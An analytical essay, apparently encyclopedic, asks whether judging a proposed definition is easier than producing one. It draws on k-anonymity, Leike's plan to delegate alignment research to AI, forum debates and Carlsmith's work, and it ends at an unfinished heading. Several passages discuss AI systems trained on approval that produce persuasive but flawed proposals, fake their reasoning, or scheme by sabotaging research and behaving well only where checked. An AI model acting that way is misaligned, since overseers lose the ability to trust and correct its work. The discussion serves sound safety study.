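# Whether evaluating a proposed definition is easier than producing one

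## What it means to produce a definition and to evaluate one

To produce a definition in philosophy, mathematics or computer science is to state precisely what falls under an informal idea, such as knowledge, randomness or privacy, which is called the definition's target notion. To evaluate a definition is to judge whether it captures its target notion and serves its author's purpose. Many people assume that evaluating is easier, much as most readers can recognise a good novel that they could not have written. Researchers who hope to have humans oversee the work of AI systems, as in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, plan to rely on this assumption. The difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognising one is usually called the generation–verification gap. Whether definitions show such a gap depends on what evaluating one involves, most of which can be illustrated with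 a definition from the field of data privacy.

### k-anonymity

In the 1990s the Group Insurance Commission of Massachusetts, which buys health insurance for state employees, gave researchers the medical records of about 135,000 employees and family members, and sold a copy to industry. The commission believed the records were anonymous, but they included each person's ZIP code, birth date and sex. Latanya Sweeney, then a doctoral student, paid twenty dollars for the Cambridge voter list, which gave the same three details alongside each voter's name. William Weld, the governor, lived in Cambridge. Six people on the list had his birth date, three of them were men, and he was the only one in his ZIP code, so anyone with both files could pick out his medical record.

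Sweeney (2002), in *k-anonymity*, proposed a definition meant to stop this. The quasi-identifier is the set of columns that an outsider could match against another source, such as a voter list. A table satisfies k-anonymity if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least k rows. A hospital can meet this condition by making its data less precise, for instance by publishing an age range instead of an age. With k = 4, someone who knows a neighbour's age and ZIP code will find at least four matching rows and cannot tell which one is the neighbour's.

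In 2006 Machanavajjhala, Gehrke and colleagues, in *ℓ-Diversity*, published an example of a table that meets this condition for k = 4 and still gives its patients away. Four of its rows look like this, with x for a digit that the (fictitious) hospital withholds:

| Row | ZIP code | Age | Nationality | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130xx | 30–39 | withheld | cancer |
| 2 | 130xx | 30–39 | withheld | cancer |
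| 3 | 130xx | 30–39 | withheld | cancer |
| 4 | 130xx | 30–39 | withheld | cancer |

Alice has seen an ambulance take her neighbour Bob to this hospital. She knows that he is 31 and lives in ZIP code 13053. She cannot tell which of the four rows is Bob's, but she still learns his disease because all four rows list the same one.

Confirming that the table satisfies the definition only requires counting to four. This is checking against a definition, which means deciding whether a given item meets a standard that people have already accepted. Checking can be easy even when making the item is hard. The journal version of Machanavajjhala's *ℓ-Diversity* notes that Meyerson and Williams proved in 2004 that k-anonymization is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast general method for making a table k-anonymous while blurring it as little as possible. k-anonymous tables therefore have a generation–verification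 gap, but that gap doesn't help someone decide whether k-anonymity is a good definition of privacy.

That question took years to settle. Sweeney's paper defining k-anonymity illustrates it with a table of eleven patients and k = 2. In that table, two black women born in 1965 share a quasi-identifier, and both have hypertension. Two white men born in 1967 share another, and both have chest pain. So in two of the table's five groups, everyone has the same diagnosis. Sweeney went on to describe three attacks on k-anonymous releases, which work by matching rows by their order, linking two releases of the same data, and linking releases made at different times. She gave a remedy for each, but none of the three attacks involves rows that share a diagnosis.

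Sweeney could fairly answer that k-anonymity was meant to protect the identity of the people in the data, not their diagnoses, and that she warned that other inference attacks might remain. But her paper also describes its general aim as protecting identities "or other sensitive properties found in the data", and by 2006, according to Machanavajjhala and colleagues, people were widely discussing k-anonymity as a definition of privacy in data publishing. Bob's table refutes k-anonymity if the target notion is that nobody can learn Bob's illness from the release, but not if it is only that nobody can tell which row is Bob's. An evaluator has to decide which notion is meant before judging the definition, and the definition's text does not settle it.

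By the simplest count, four years passed between the publication of k-anonymity and the publication of its defect. But a remedy was in print before Sweeney's 2002 paper, the best-known statement of the definition. Machanavajjhala and colleagues acknowledge in the journal version of their paper that Øhrn and Ohno-Machado's work on anonymizing medical records, *Using Boolean reasoning to anonymize databases* (1999), had introduced a notion meant to counter groups whose members all share one diagnosis. One form of that notion coincides with one form of their own proposal. Sweeney's paper does not cite the 1999 work, and k-anonymity grew in popularity despite the earlier remedy.

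The same fault appears in large tables. Machanavajjhala and colleagues considered a file of 60,000 people with three equally common conditions, divided into groups of five rows. The chance that all five rows in a group have the same condition is 3 × (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 81, so they estimated that about 148 of the 12,000 groups would be uniform, exposing some 740 people. They also tested real data. From 4.6 million sales records from the retailer Lands End, with the cost of the item, sorted into bands, as the sensitive column, they generated every 3-anonymous version that blurred the data no more than necessary. Two of the three versions had uniform groups, which revealed the sensitive value for more than 1,000 records. In a census extract with salary class as the sensitive column, eight of nine minimal 6-anonymous tables had the fault. With occupation as the sensitive column, only one of twelve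 did, so how often the fault occurs depends a good deal on the data.

### Three tasks inside evaluation

A definition D captures its target notion T if the cases that satisfy D are exactly those that fall under T. A counterexample is a case that satisfies D but does not fall under T, or one that falls under T but does not satisfy D. Bob's table is the first kind, because it is 4-anonymous but not private. A list of a town's councillors with their ages and committees is the second kind. It has a different row for each person, so it fails 2-anonymity, but it discloses nothing that was not already public.

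A single counterexample shows that a definition fails, and once someone has found it, others can usually follow it in a minute or so. Some counterexamples are much harder to find than others. The uniform group is visible in the table itself, but Machanavajjhala and colleagues gave another example that is not. Alice's pen-friend Umeko, a 21-year-old Japanese woman, is in the same hospital, and her four possible rows show two cases of heart disease and two of viral infection. Alice knows that heart disease is very rare among Japanese people, so she concludes with near certainty that Umeko has a viral infection. To think of this case, an evaluator has to bring in a fact from epidemiology that appears in neither the definition nor the table.

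Showing that a definition has no counterexample is a different task, because the claim covers every case. For a definition of privacy, that means every table and everything an attacker might already know. Sweeney acknowledged that a data holder cannot consider every possible attack in advance, and that her work mainly sought to protect against known ones. Machanavajjhala and colleagues had the same difficulty with their replacement, ℓ-diversity, which requires each group of matching rows to contain a good spread of sensitive values. Suppose the four patients in a group have flu, flu, asthma and diabetes, and take drugs A, B, C and C respectively. Both the diagnoses and the drugs are varied, but an attacker who learns only that Bob, one of the four, does not have flu can infer that he takes drug C. Machanavajjhala and colleagues found this problem themselves and amended the definition so that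 each sensitive column must stay varied even among patients who match on the other sensitive columns. The amendment deals with that counterexample but does not rule out others.

The remaining task is to judge whether the definition is useful. The best-known criteria come from *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), where the philosopher of science Rudolf Carnap discussed "explication", his word for replacing an informal concept with an exact one. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one that people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old one, though Carnap allowed considerable differences. It should be exact, with explicit rules of use that connect it to other scientific concepts. It should be fruitful, meaning that it lets people state many general laws or theorems. It should also be as simple as the other three requirements permit.

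A reader of k-anonymity in 2002 could have judged its exactness and simplicity immediately. Its similarity is tested by counterexamples. Its fruitfulness could be judged only by what people went on to do with it, and there k-anonymity did well. It is monotonic: if a table satisfies it, so does every blurrier version of that table. A search program that finds a table meeting the standard can therefore skip all the blurrier versions, and the efficient algorithms for anonymizing data depend on this shortcut. Machanavajjhala and colleagues proved that ℓ-diversity is also monotonic, so they could reuse the existing algorithms by replacing the k-anonymity test with one for ℓ-diversity. k-anonymity also led to other privacy definitions, as the title of a later account on the blog Ted is writing things, *k-anonymity, the parent of all privacy definitions*, suggests.

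"l-Diversity: Privacy Beyond k-Anonymity" considers an ideal called Bayes-optimal privacy, under which the release should hardly change what an attacker believes about anyone. This comes much closer to the target notion than k-anonymity does, but it is nearly useless in practice, because the publisher would have to know what the attacker knows, and because it lacks monotonicity. A definition can therefore be more fruitful than one that is more faithful to the target. Someone who evaluated definitions only by looking for counterexamples would have rejected k-anonymity, and perhaps the work that led to its repair.

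### The search argument

There is a general argument that producing an answer should be harder than recognising one. Suppose Ann can tell whether any candidate answer to a problem is right. Then she can also solve the problem by checking a list of candidates until one passes. If there are N candidates and each check takes time c, finding an answer takes at most N × c. So given a list of candidates, the gap between the two abilities is the time spent searching.

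Finding an answer may take far more work than checking one. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the product. Checking a proposed answer takes a split second. Trying candidates one at a time would mean testing roughly 10¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers, and although mathematicians know much faster methods, none is close to feasible on ordinary computers at this size.

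The P versus NP problem in computer science is whether cleverness can always avoid the search. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. NP is the class for which a "yes" answer comes with a certificate that a computer can check that quickly, as a filled-in grid certifies that a sudoku has a solution. If P equals NP, then any solution that can be checked quickly can also be found quickly, in this generous sense of "quickly". Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it, so Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) go too far in *The Future of Facts* when they write that for many problems of this kind generating a solution is "provably harder" than checking one. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) correctly write in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that such problems must exist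 if P ≠ NP.

Motwani and colleagues also made the gap measurable, in a way that shows the role of search. Q(x, y) is the quality, from 0 to 1, of response y to prompt x. A language model's generative ability G is the average of Q over single responses. Its verification ability V(N) is the average of Q when the model writes N responses and picks the one it ranks highest. The model shows a gap if V(N) − G is above zero for some N. In their tests on short fiction, the stories that a model picked from its own drafts beat single drafts more than half the time from N = 2 onwards, and the advantage grew with N. The method requires a way to judge Q, and in the fiction tests a stronger model did this. But the quality of a proposed definition of privacy is itself in dispute, and if there were an agreed Q for it, there would be little left to evaluate.

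### Ruling out counterexamples is also a search

The search argument assumes that each check takes little work. Checking a finished sudoku means looking over 27 rows, columns and boxes, but a proposed definition has no such list. Sweeney's definition is one sentence long, yet confirming that it captures privacy would mean going through every table and every attacker. Other fields have the same imbalance. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay mostly about how many tasks are easier to verify than to solve, gives the example of a novel diet. Proposing that people eat only bison and broccoli takes a few words, but finding out whether the diet benefits a general population would take years.

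P versus NP is a poor guide to such cases because NP contains, by definition, only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a short online essay, makes this point and offers a counterexample. Writing a program that halts is trivial, but no single procedure can decide whether any given program halts, as Alan Turing showed in 1936.

Commenters on the essay reasonably objected that the comparison is unfair, because the writer of the program can choose an easy one while the verifier must check whatever program they are given. Verifying is much easier if the verifier may reject any program that does not obviously halt, or may insist on a proof. The difficulty also depends on what the producer supplies, as one commenter's example shows. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to confirm that a large number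 is the product of exactly two primes. If the person who made the number also supplies the two primes, confirming it is quick.

Evaluators of definitions can also send a definition back or ask for supporting material, and its author can supply theorems, worked examples and a list of objections that the definition survives. This material helps, but it is hard to see what could serve the same purpose as the two primes, because the target notion is informal, and a proof that the definition matches it would need formal statements of both.

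Another commenter suggested splitting the dispute into two claims, both likely true: that doing something for all inputs is harder than doing it for one, and that picking out a noteworthy example is harder than confirming that it is noteworthy. Applied to definitions, this means that evaluation has its own gap between generation and verification. Finding a counterexample is generation, and confirming one that somebody else has found is verification, which is easy. A person who approves a definition without help from others is claiming to have looked for counterexamples and found none, so they have to do the harder part themselves. When single cases are quick to judge, deciding whether a definition has no counterexample up to a given size is a problem in co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have certificates that a computer can check quickly. Here the certificate is a single counterexample.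 Nobody knows of a comparably short way to prove in general that such claims are true, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

A little arithmetic gives the scale. Suppose a definition goes wrong in 1 case in 1,000, and a reviewer tries cases at random, recognising a bad one whenever it comes up. The chance of meeting at least one bad case in n tries is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

which comes to 9.5% for n = 100 and 63% for n = 1,000. It takes about 3,000 cases to reach 95%. So a reviewer who approves such a definition after 100 clean cases, which would be an unusually thorough review of a philosophical proposal, commits a false acceptance (approval of a defective definition) about nine times in ten. A clean result is also weak evidence. Someone who began by thinking it an even bet that the definition had a defect of this size should, after 100 clean cases, still put the odds at about 47%. After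 1,000 clean cases the figure is 27%.

Good reviewers look for borderline cases, where definitions tend to fail, rather than picking cases at random. If skill raises the chance that a chosen case exposes the defect from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, then 100 cases find it 87% of the time. This is probably the best reason for optimism about expert evaluation, but it holds only to the extent that experts know where to look. Adding reviewers also helps less if they think alike. Ten people who each try a different set of 100 cases have a 63% chance of finding the 1-in-1,000 defect, but only a 9.5% chance if they all try the same 100.

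The calculation also assumes that a reviewer who meets a bad case will recognize it, and for k-anonymity this seems to have been the weak assumption. If 1 group in 81 is uniform, a reviewer who inspected 100 groups would have had a 71% chance of finding at least one. Sweeney's printed example contained two, so readers did not have to search for them. But to see the problem, a reader had to look beyond the columns that the definition mentions and compare the diagnoses.

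## The dispute over delegating conceptual work to AI systems

People who miss the defects in one another's definitions will probably miss them in definitions that AI systems write, and AI systems can write many more. This matters for a plan that Jan Leike, then on the alignment team at OpenAI, proposed in the 2022 blog post *alignment mvp*. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Some of it is experimental, and some is working out what the intention amounts to, which often means producing definitions. Leike suggested that humans could build a "minimal viable product" (the MVP of the title), an AI system aligned well enough to do useful alignment research, and use its work to align more capable systems, rather than solve the whole problem themselves.

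### Leike's claim

The plan needs someone to judge the system's work. Leike thought humans could do this because "evaluation is often easier than generation". He found it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with a good one, and he asked what the best of 100, or of a million, ideas from a future language model would look like. This is the search argument, with the machine supplying the candidates and the human checking them. Humans would not need fundamentally new ideas of their own as long as they could recognise a good proposal, possibly with help from AI assistants they trusted.

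He also argued that leaving AI systems out would not avoid the difficulty. If humans cannot evaluate an alignment proposal even with AI assistance, they cannot evaluate one that a human wrote either, which will obstruct its adoption. This fairly answers those who want humans to do all the work because evaluation is hard, but it does not show that evaluation is easy. It also relies on the assumption that people avoid using what they cannot evaluate, and the popularity of k-anonymity suggests that they often don't.

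In his 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike called the principle that evaluation is easier than generation very general. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and a shopper can choose a smartphone without knowing how to build one. He allowed some exceptions from cryptography, where encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and writing your signature is easier than telling whether a given scribble is yours. But he claimed that academic research, including alignment research, follows the rule.

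The sporting example is weaker than it looks because everyone accepts the rules of a tennis match before it begins, so deciding who won is checking against a definition. The smartphone example is closer to evaluating a definition, since the shopper has to decide what makes a phone good, but she can judge by her own preferences. Someone evaluating a definition of privacy has no accepted rules to apply and can't settle the question by personal preference.

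### Proposals that look good to a reviewer

Leike's post set off an argument in the online thread *A minimal viable product for alignment*. The two who argued longest were probably John Wentworth, who does theoretical research on agents, and Paul Christiano, who then headed the Alignment Research Center. One participant contrasts the centre's approach with the critic's, and in 2024 a commenter recalled Wentworth and Christiano debating the subject in a 2022 thread.

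The critic objected that Leike had ignored the main problem. If developers train a system to produce strategies that look promising to human reviewers, they also reward strategies that fool the reviewers, even if the system doesn't intend to deceive anyone. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. For example, early readers of k-anonymity focused on the columns an outsider could match against a voter list. A system trained on their approval would get better at writing definitions that deal with those columns, but it would not be rewarded for dealing with the diagnoses.

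The defender replied that the size of this problem depends on the field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, recognising a good answer is far easier than finding one, even without formal theorem statements. In other fields, where everything rests on complicated judgements, evaluating an answer is not much easier than producing one. Alignment seemed to the defender to fall in between, with some strands much easier to evaluate than others.

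The critic argued that evaluation is easy only where people have already found robust formulations of the concepts they study, and that this is true even within physics. On this view, alignment research does not yet have such formulations, and finding them is the point of foundational work on agency. The defender disagreed, arguing that people can recognise a robust formulation much more easily than they can generate one, even if recognition takes effort.

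A robust formulation is a definition that captures its target notion. If the critic is right, evaluating alignment research will become easy only after someone produces the right definitions, and whoever has to recognise those definitions will lack the help that makes evaluation easy elsewhere. The defender replies that people will recognise them anyway, as mathematicians and physicists did. But the defender named fields rather than particular formulations, and whether people recognised the good formulations quickly is a historical question.

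Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the history, arguing that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, as philosophy and cryptography have shown. In this commenter's view, formalising an argument is difficult and helps little, because only an informal argument can connect the formal concepts with the ideas that people started from. Even if people learn to distrust their sense of a good argument and keep looking for flaws, they still need to know when it is safe to stop.

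The reply was that in cryptography it is plainly easier, at every stage, to recognise a good cipher, an attack, a good formalism or a sound argument that a formalism is inadequate than to devise one. People make mistakes, but many historical ones involved fairly obvious gaps, which people would have had a reason to explore with cheap AI labour.

The other commenter gave the example of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher that experts widely consider secure, although nobody can prove it. Designing it may have taken about a tenth of the work that went into learning what makes a cipher good, such as discovering the attacks it has to withstand. The tenth is a guess, but suppose learning to evaluate ciphers takes 100 units of work, designing one takes 10 more, and checking a finished design takes 1. Checking is then ten times easier than designing, yet delegating the design to AI reduces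 the total only from 110 units to 101. Most of the saving would have to come from AI systems that help people learn what to look for.

### Counting the convincing proposals

One participant in the thread used numbers to illustrate the worry about convincing proposals. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of 10,000 bits, each long enough for about 1,250 characters of text. Suppose 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them are coherent English, 2²⁰⁰ are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ are correct. A system that picks at random among the promising ones has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 1 in 10³⁰, of picking a correct one. To find a correct one, it needs another 100 bits of selection for correctness, each of which halves the number of candidates. Selecting more strongly for appearance cannot supply those bits.

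More careful review helps, but perhaps not enough. A follow-up suggested, again with illustrative figures, that 2³⁰⁰ proposals might persuade a reviewer in a training loop, while 2²⁵⁰ might persuade an expert who thought for a day, 2²⁰⁰ an expert who thought for a month, and 2¹⁵⁰ an expert who thought for five years. By these figures, five years of scrutiny would still leave about 10¹⁵ persuasive proposals for every correct one.

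The defender thought the argument proved too much. It also applies to human authors, and implies that nearly everything a person writes to look like good alignment work is persuasive and bad, which the defender called "kind of true and kind of not true". It also gives much the same answer however good the evaluator is, which the defender thought was obviously wrong. Fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work when the review is short, but the defender expected that doing good work would rapidly become easier when the review is long and informed critics can point out holes.

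The weak assumption in the calculation is that the author picks a definition at random. Sweeney arrived at k-anonymity by starting from a real re-identification and looking for a condition that would have prevented it, and a process like that produces sound definitions far more often than chance does. So the question is what process an AI system follows, and several people in the thread thought it might differ from a human's in ways that matter to the reviewer.

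One difference is that human proposals contain honest mistakes but have not been selected for looking sound while being unsound. Reviewers rely on this without noticing. For example, a reader of Sweeney's paper could assume that she had reported the attacks she knew about. If an AI system has learned from reviewers' approval, that training has also shaped its list of attacks that a definition withstands, so a reader cannot assume the list is candid.

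The critic added that human authors can examine and trust the thinking that led to a proposal, and that careful authors can show that thinking to others. Faking a whole train of thought is harder for a human than faking a conclusion. An AI system's thinking may be so unlike ours that it would find it easier to fake a train of thought that humans can follow than to have one. Another participant suggested training systems to imitate existing alignment research instead of rewarding them for approval. That would remove the pressure to fool reviewers, but it would also carry over whatever blind spots the existing research has.

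### The weak version and the strong version

One comment in the thread, presumably by Leike because its writer links to Leike's blog as their own, distinguishes two versions of the claim that evaluation is easier than generation. The strong version is that humans can tell all good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. If that were true, training a system on human ratings should in principle be enough for the minimal viable product, but the writer thought this version unlikely. The weak version is that humans with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. The writer was generally optimistic about this version.

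The strong version tolerates false rejections, because the system can always produce more proposals, but it does not tolerate false acceptances. A calculation shows why. Let p be the share of proposed definitions that are sound, a the chance that a reviewer approves a sound one, and b the chance that the reviewer approves a defective one. The share of approved definitions that are sound is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

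Suppose a system writes a million definitions, of which 1 in 1,000 is sound, and a reviewer approves 90% of the sound ones and 1% of the defective ones. The reviewer then approves 900 sound definitions and 9,990 defective ones, so about 8% of the approved definitions are sound. Writing another million definitions would not raise that share. A stricter reviewer who approves only 10% of the sound definitions and 1 in 100,000 of the defective ones would approve 100 sound definitions and about 10 defective ones, so about 91% would be sound. The stricter reviewer rejects 900 sound definitions, but the system can easily replace them.

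Both reviewers could satisfy the weak version, since approving definitions might be much less work for them than writing them. Only the second would be very useful, and even the second falls short of the strong version. Strictness helps only if a reviewer rejects defective definitions at a higher rate than sound ones. Rejecting nine in ten of both leaves the share of defective definitions among those approved unchanged.

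Leike hoped that AI assistants would make people better reviewers. In his 2023 talk he sorted tasks into levels. Level one contains the tasks that humans can evaluate reliably on their own. Level two contains tasks that humans can evaluate with an assistant trained only on level-one tasks, and so on. Most people can't find every bug in a large code base, but they can check a bug that an assistant points out. Level two would therefore make available all the alignment research that is free of flaws humans could confirm once someone pointed them out.

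k-anonymity would probably have failed at level two, since anyone shown Bob's table can confirm the problem, and Umeko's case needs only one fact looked up. But the disagreement over whether the definition was about identities or illnesses would remain, and pointing out more tables would not resolve it. Nor is an assistant's silence worth much unless the assistant is good at finding flaws. Leike's own example assumed one that was "perfect at finding all the bugs", and he regarded knowing when to trust the assistant as an open problem. He worried that a system might recognise a task as too hard for its overseers to check and do whatever it liked.

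### Programs that halt

Wentworth's formal counterexample in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* was that writing a program that halts is trivial, while deciding whether any given program halts is impossible. The standard proof of this impossibility supposes that some procedure H can correctly determine whether any program halts on any input. Someone could then write a program D that takes another program's text as input and uses H to determine whether that program halts when run on its own text. D then does the opposite, running forever if H's result is "halts" and halting if it is "runs forever". When D is run on its own text, H's result about D is therefore wrong in either case, so no such procedure exists.

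The main reply to *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* appealed to everyday experience of delegating work. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, and people can tell that software is useful to them more easily than they can write it. On this view, the halting example shows only that borderline cases are hard to judge, which is true even of simple questions such as whether a pile of sand is more than six inches tall. Anyone can make such a pile by making it twelve inches tall, but judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments and a philosophical ruling on what "tall" means. Someone who has ordered a tall pile can avoid the problem by asking for a taller one.

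This works for sand because extra height does no harm, but a definition can be too strict as well as too loose. A data officer who asks for a stricter definition of privacy gets fewer cases like Bob's but more like the list of councillors, where the definition forbids a harmless publication. Asking for a stricter definition is a good strategy if the officer cares only about leaks. If the definition must also be useful, the officer cannot avoid the borderline.

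A defender of the essay answered that the example is about adversaries. The verifier must handle every possible input, and an opponent will look for inputs that fool the verifier and the person behind it. The defender argued that reviewing papers seems easy because reviewers do not have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence. The reply was that under that penalty nobody would feel competent to write papers either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching bad work.

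The two sides came closest to agreeing on software security. Both accepted that confirming that an arbitrary program is secure is harder than writing a secure one, since an attacker can concentrate on one spot while the defender has to watch everywhere. The optimist argued that a claimed security hole is usually easy to confirm, and that AI systems can make the claims. A good test of this is the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves. The optimist looked at some of the results and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out.

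This is encouraging for definitions, because most counterexamples are also easy to follow once found. The pessimists had two answers. The first was that if people could not recognise some flaws even when shown them, they would mostly fail to notice that such flaws existed, so not having seen any is weak evidence that there are none. The optimist's response was to look for flaws that take an hour to recognise, or ten, or a hundred, and to use fields such as software, where an attack can show that a flaw is real. Definitions can rarely be tested this way. The pessimists' second answer was that a helper who only points out problems leaves its user fixing them and asking again, without ever establishing that no problems remain.

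### Properties that buyers do not check

Wentworth returned to the subject in 2024 in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, where he guessed that most of his disagreements with Christiano came from Christiano's belief that verifying solutions was generally easy. As evidence against this belief, Wentworth pointed to the objects in his house. If he picked one at random, such as his keyboard or his refrigerator, and researched it in depth, he would usually find faults that he had not noticed and would have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix such faults because buyers do not notice them. In the comments, he described a chair, desk and screen whose arrangement held his neck at an awkward angle. He adjusted without thinking, got a sore neck much later, and then had to work out why.

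He expected the same from alignment work. Because the person delegating it does not know what to pay attention to, the work would be good in the respects that person checks and bad in others that matter.

Several commenters thought that Wentworth was attacking a claim nobody had made. They said the actual claim is that verification is easier than generation, so a refrigerator's hidden faults count against it only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing those faults. One commenter could tell that a pepper grinder ground pepper without having any idea how to make one. Another said that when he researched popular products, he mostly found clever features he had missed. A third said that Wentworth had misdescribed the views of Christiano, who thinks, for instance, that it is hard to judge whether someone is good at their job.

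The comparative claim is enough for refrigerators because a flawed refrigerator is better than none, but a flawed definition may be worse than none if people act on it. For example, a hospital might publish its records because they are 4-anonymous when it would otherwise have kept them to itself, leaving Bob worse off than if the definition had not existed.

A commenter accused Wentworth of moving between a modest claim, that some properties are hard to verify, and a bold one, that most important properties are. He replied that for AI risk he needed only one property that is both hard to verify and necessary for survival. His candidates included strategic deception and whether a system's notion of "human" or "dead" generalises in the same way as ours. The second is a question about definitions. If a system's concept of death matched ours in every case anyone had checked but differed in a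 new one, the concept would have a hidden defect. The commenter answered that strategic deception covers many features, some of which people can verify, and that finding the simpler forms gives evidence about whether to continue.

The thread also has a reply to the argument from P and NP that applies directly to definitions. Suppose an AI system gives someone a mathematical proof that a particular refrigerator is the best one for them by their own long-term values. They may be able to check every step without knowing whether the proof makes the right assumptions about those values. Another commenter observed that more computing power would not help, because nobody knows how to write "choose the best refrigerator for me" as a computational problem.

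The difficulty of evaluation also depends on how much of the work the evaluator sees. One commenter described approving a colleague's finished code much faster than he could have written it, but being lost when the work was half done and he saw only the next step. He also often could not tell whether a feature was the right one to build until people had used it for a few months. Checking the theorems that follow from a definition is like reviewing the finished code. Judging the definition's fruitfulness is like judging the feature, and a reviewer who has to approve or reject a new concept on the day it arrives will not have seen it in use.

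### Carlsmith's division

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" research, they check whether a clear quantitative measure has improved. In "normal science", which for him includes mathematics, they check whether the hypothesis fits the data or whether the proof is correct. In conceptual research, they can't rely mainly on experiments or formal methods and have to depend on "just thinking about it". His main examples of conceptual research are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. He considers humanity's record of reaching consensus and making clear progress much weaker in these areas.

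Work on a single definition can fall into all these categories, as privacy research shows:

| Kind of evaluation | Question about anonymised data |
|---|---|
| Number-go-up | Does this program reach 4-anonymity with less blurring than the last one? |
| Normal science | Is the proof that ℓ-diversity is monotonic correct? How many uniform groups do real tables contain? |
| Conceptual | Is a k-anonymous table private? |

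A research programme can make a lot of checkable progress even if the definition it relies on is wrong. The algorithms for k-anonymity got faster, and the proofs about them were sound, whether or not k-anonymity kept a patient's illness private.

Carlsmith is optimistic about handing empirical alignment research to AI systems, but less so about conceptual work, because evaluating it relies on "humans think about it", which he considers a weak way of evaluating anything. He proposes automating empirical research first and using it to help automate conceptual research. Large numbers of automated researchers could run experiments on evaluation methods. Some of these methods focus on the output, for example by using AI assistants to help people judge a piece of research. He doubts how far that can go, and finds it hard to see average online crowd workers evaluating new string theory even with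 such help. Other methods focus on the process that produced the output. Researchers would study how a system behaves on tasks where they can check the answers, and run experiments to learn whether the same good behaviour carries over to tasks where they can't.

For definitions, this would mean testing an AI system on cases where people now agree about the defect before deciding whether to trust its judgement of a new definition. The proposal doesn't require humans to be good at conceptual evaluation from the start, but it does need either some conceptual cases with known answers or a reason to think that skill at checking proofs and experiments carries over to judging concepts. The known cases are also the ones that people have written about, so a language model that rejects k-anonymity may have learned Bob's table from its training data. If so, its verdict would not show how it would judge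 a definition whose defect nobody has published.

The proposal also depends on the systems not working against their overseers. Carlsmith calls a system that works against them to gain power a schemer, and treats this possibility separately because it raises the standard that evaluation has to meet. A schemer might sabotage its research in ways that reviewers are unlikely to notice, or withhold good work. It might also behave well on tasks where researchers can check the answers so that they will trust it on the others. Even a reviewer who never approved a bad definition could not prevent a system from withholding a sound one.

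## Knowledge as justified true belief

In Plato's *Theaetetus*, written in about 369 BCE, Socrates compares himself to his mother, a midwife. He calls himself "sterile in point of wisdom", in the translation on the classical texts website Perseids. He has no answers of his own, but he claims he can tell whether other people's ideas are real offspring or phantoms. He tests the ideas of Theaetetus, a young mathematician, about what knowledge is.

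Theaetetus first proposes that knowledge is perception, which Socrates rejects at length. Theaetetus then suggests that knowledge is true opinion, and Socrates replies that a lawyer can persuade a jury of something true about a crime that only an eyewitness could know. Finally, Theaetetus proposes that knowledge is true opinion accompanied by an "account", roughly a reason or explanation. In the Perseids text, he is pleased with this definition, and Socrates wonders whether they have casually found what wise men had "grown grey" looking for.

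Socrates then finds a counterexample. A pupil spells "Theaetetus" correctly but starts "Theodorus" with a plain T, although in Greek both names begin with the letter theta. The pupil has a true opinion about how to spell "Theaetetus" and can list all its letters, but doesn't know how to spell its first syllable. So the definition fails if an account is a list of a thing's parts. If an account is a grasp of what distinguishes a thing from everything else, the definition is circular, because grasping the difference means knowing it. The dialogue ends without a definition, so Socrates has shown that he can reject bad proposals but has not had to approve a good one.

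### Recognising an answer one does not have

Plato raised a doubt about this kind of testing in another dialogue, the *Meno*. Meno asks how Socrates can search for what virtue is if he doesn't know what it is, and how he would recognise the answer if he found it. If his questions have no answer, nobody can evaluate a definition they could not already have given.

Socrates replies that the soul learned everything before birth, so learning is remembering. He demonstrates this with a slave boy who has never studied geometry. Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet, and so an area of four square feet, and asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet, which gives an area of 16, and then three feet, which gives nine. Socrates draws a new square on the diagonal of the original, and the boy confirms by counting triangles that its area is eight. The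 boy could recognise the right answer and see that both of his guesses were wrong, although he could not find the answer himself.

The demonstration can be explained without believing in souls that exist before birth. The usual modern reply to Meno, which goes back to Aristotle, is that someone can know a good deal about an answer without knowing the answer. The boy could count and knew what "twice the area" meant, so he was checking each proposed square against a definition that determined whether it was right. Nobody starts an inquiry into knowledge or virtue with such a test.

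In 1942 the American philosopher C. H. Langford put a modern form of the problem, now known as the paradox of analysis, to G. E. Moore in a volume of essays on Moore's work. For example, a brother can be defined as a male sibling. If "brother" and "male sibling" mean the same thing, the definition conveys only that a brother is a brother. If they don't, the definition is wrong. A correct definition would then be trivial, and evaluating one would mean recognising something the evaluator already knew. Moore replied in the same volume but admitted that he was not clear what the solution was.

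The main reply since then has been that people can use a word correctly without being able to state the rule they follow, as native speakers do with grammar. A correct definition can therefore tell them something new, and they can check it against their own judgements about cases. These judgements let them test a definition of knowledge roughly as counting let the boy test his answers, but they cover one case at a time, and someone has to think of the case.

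### Gettier's counterexample

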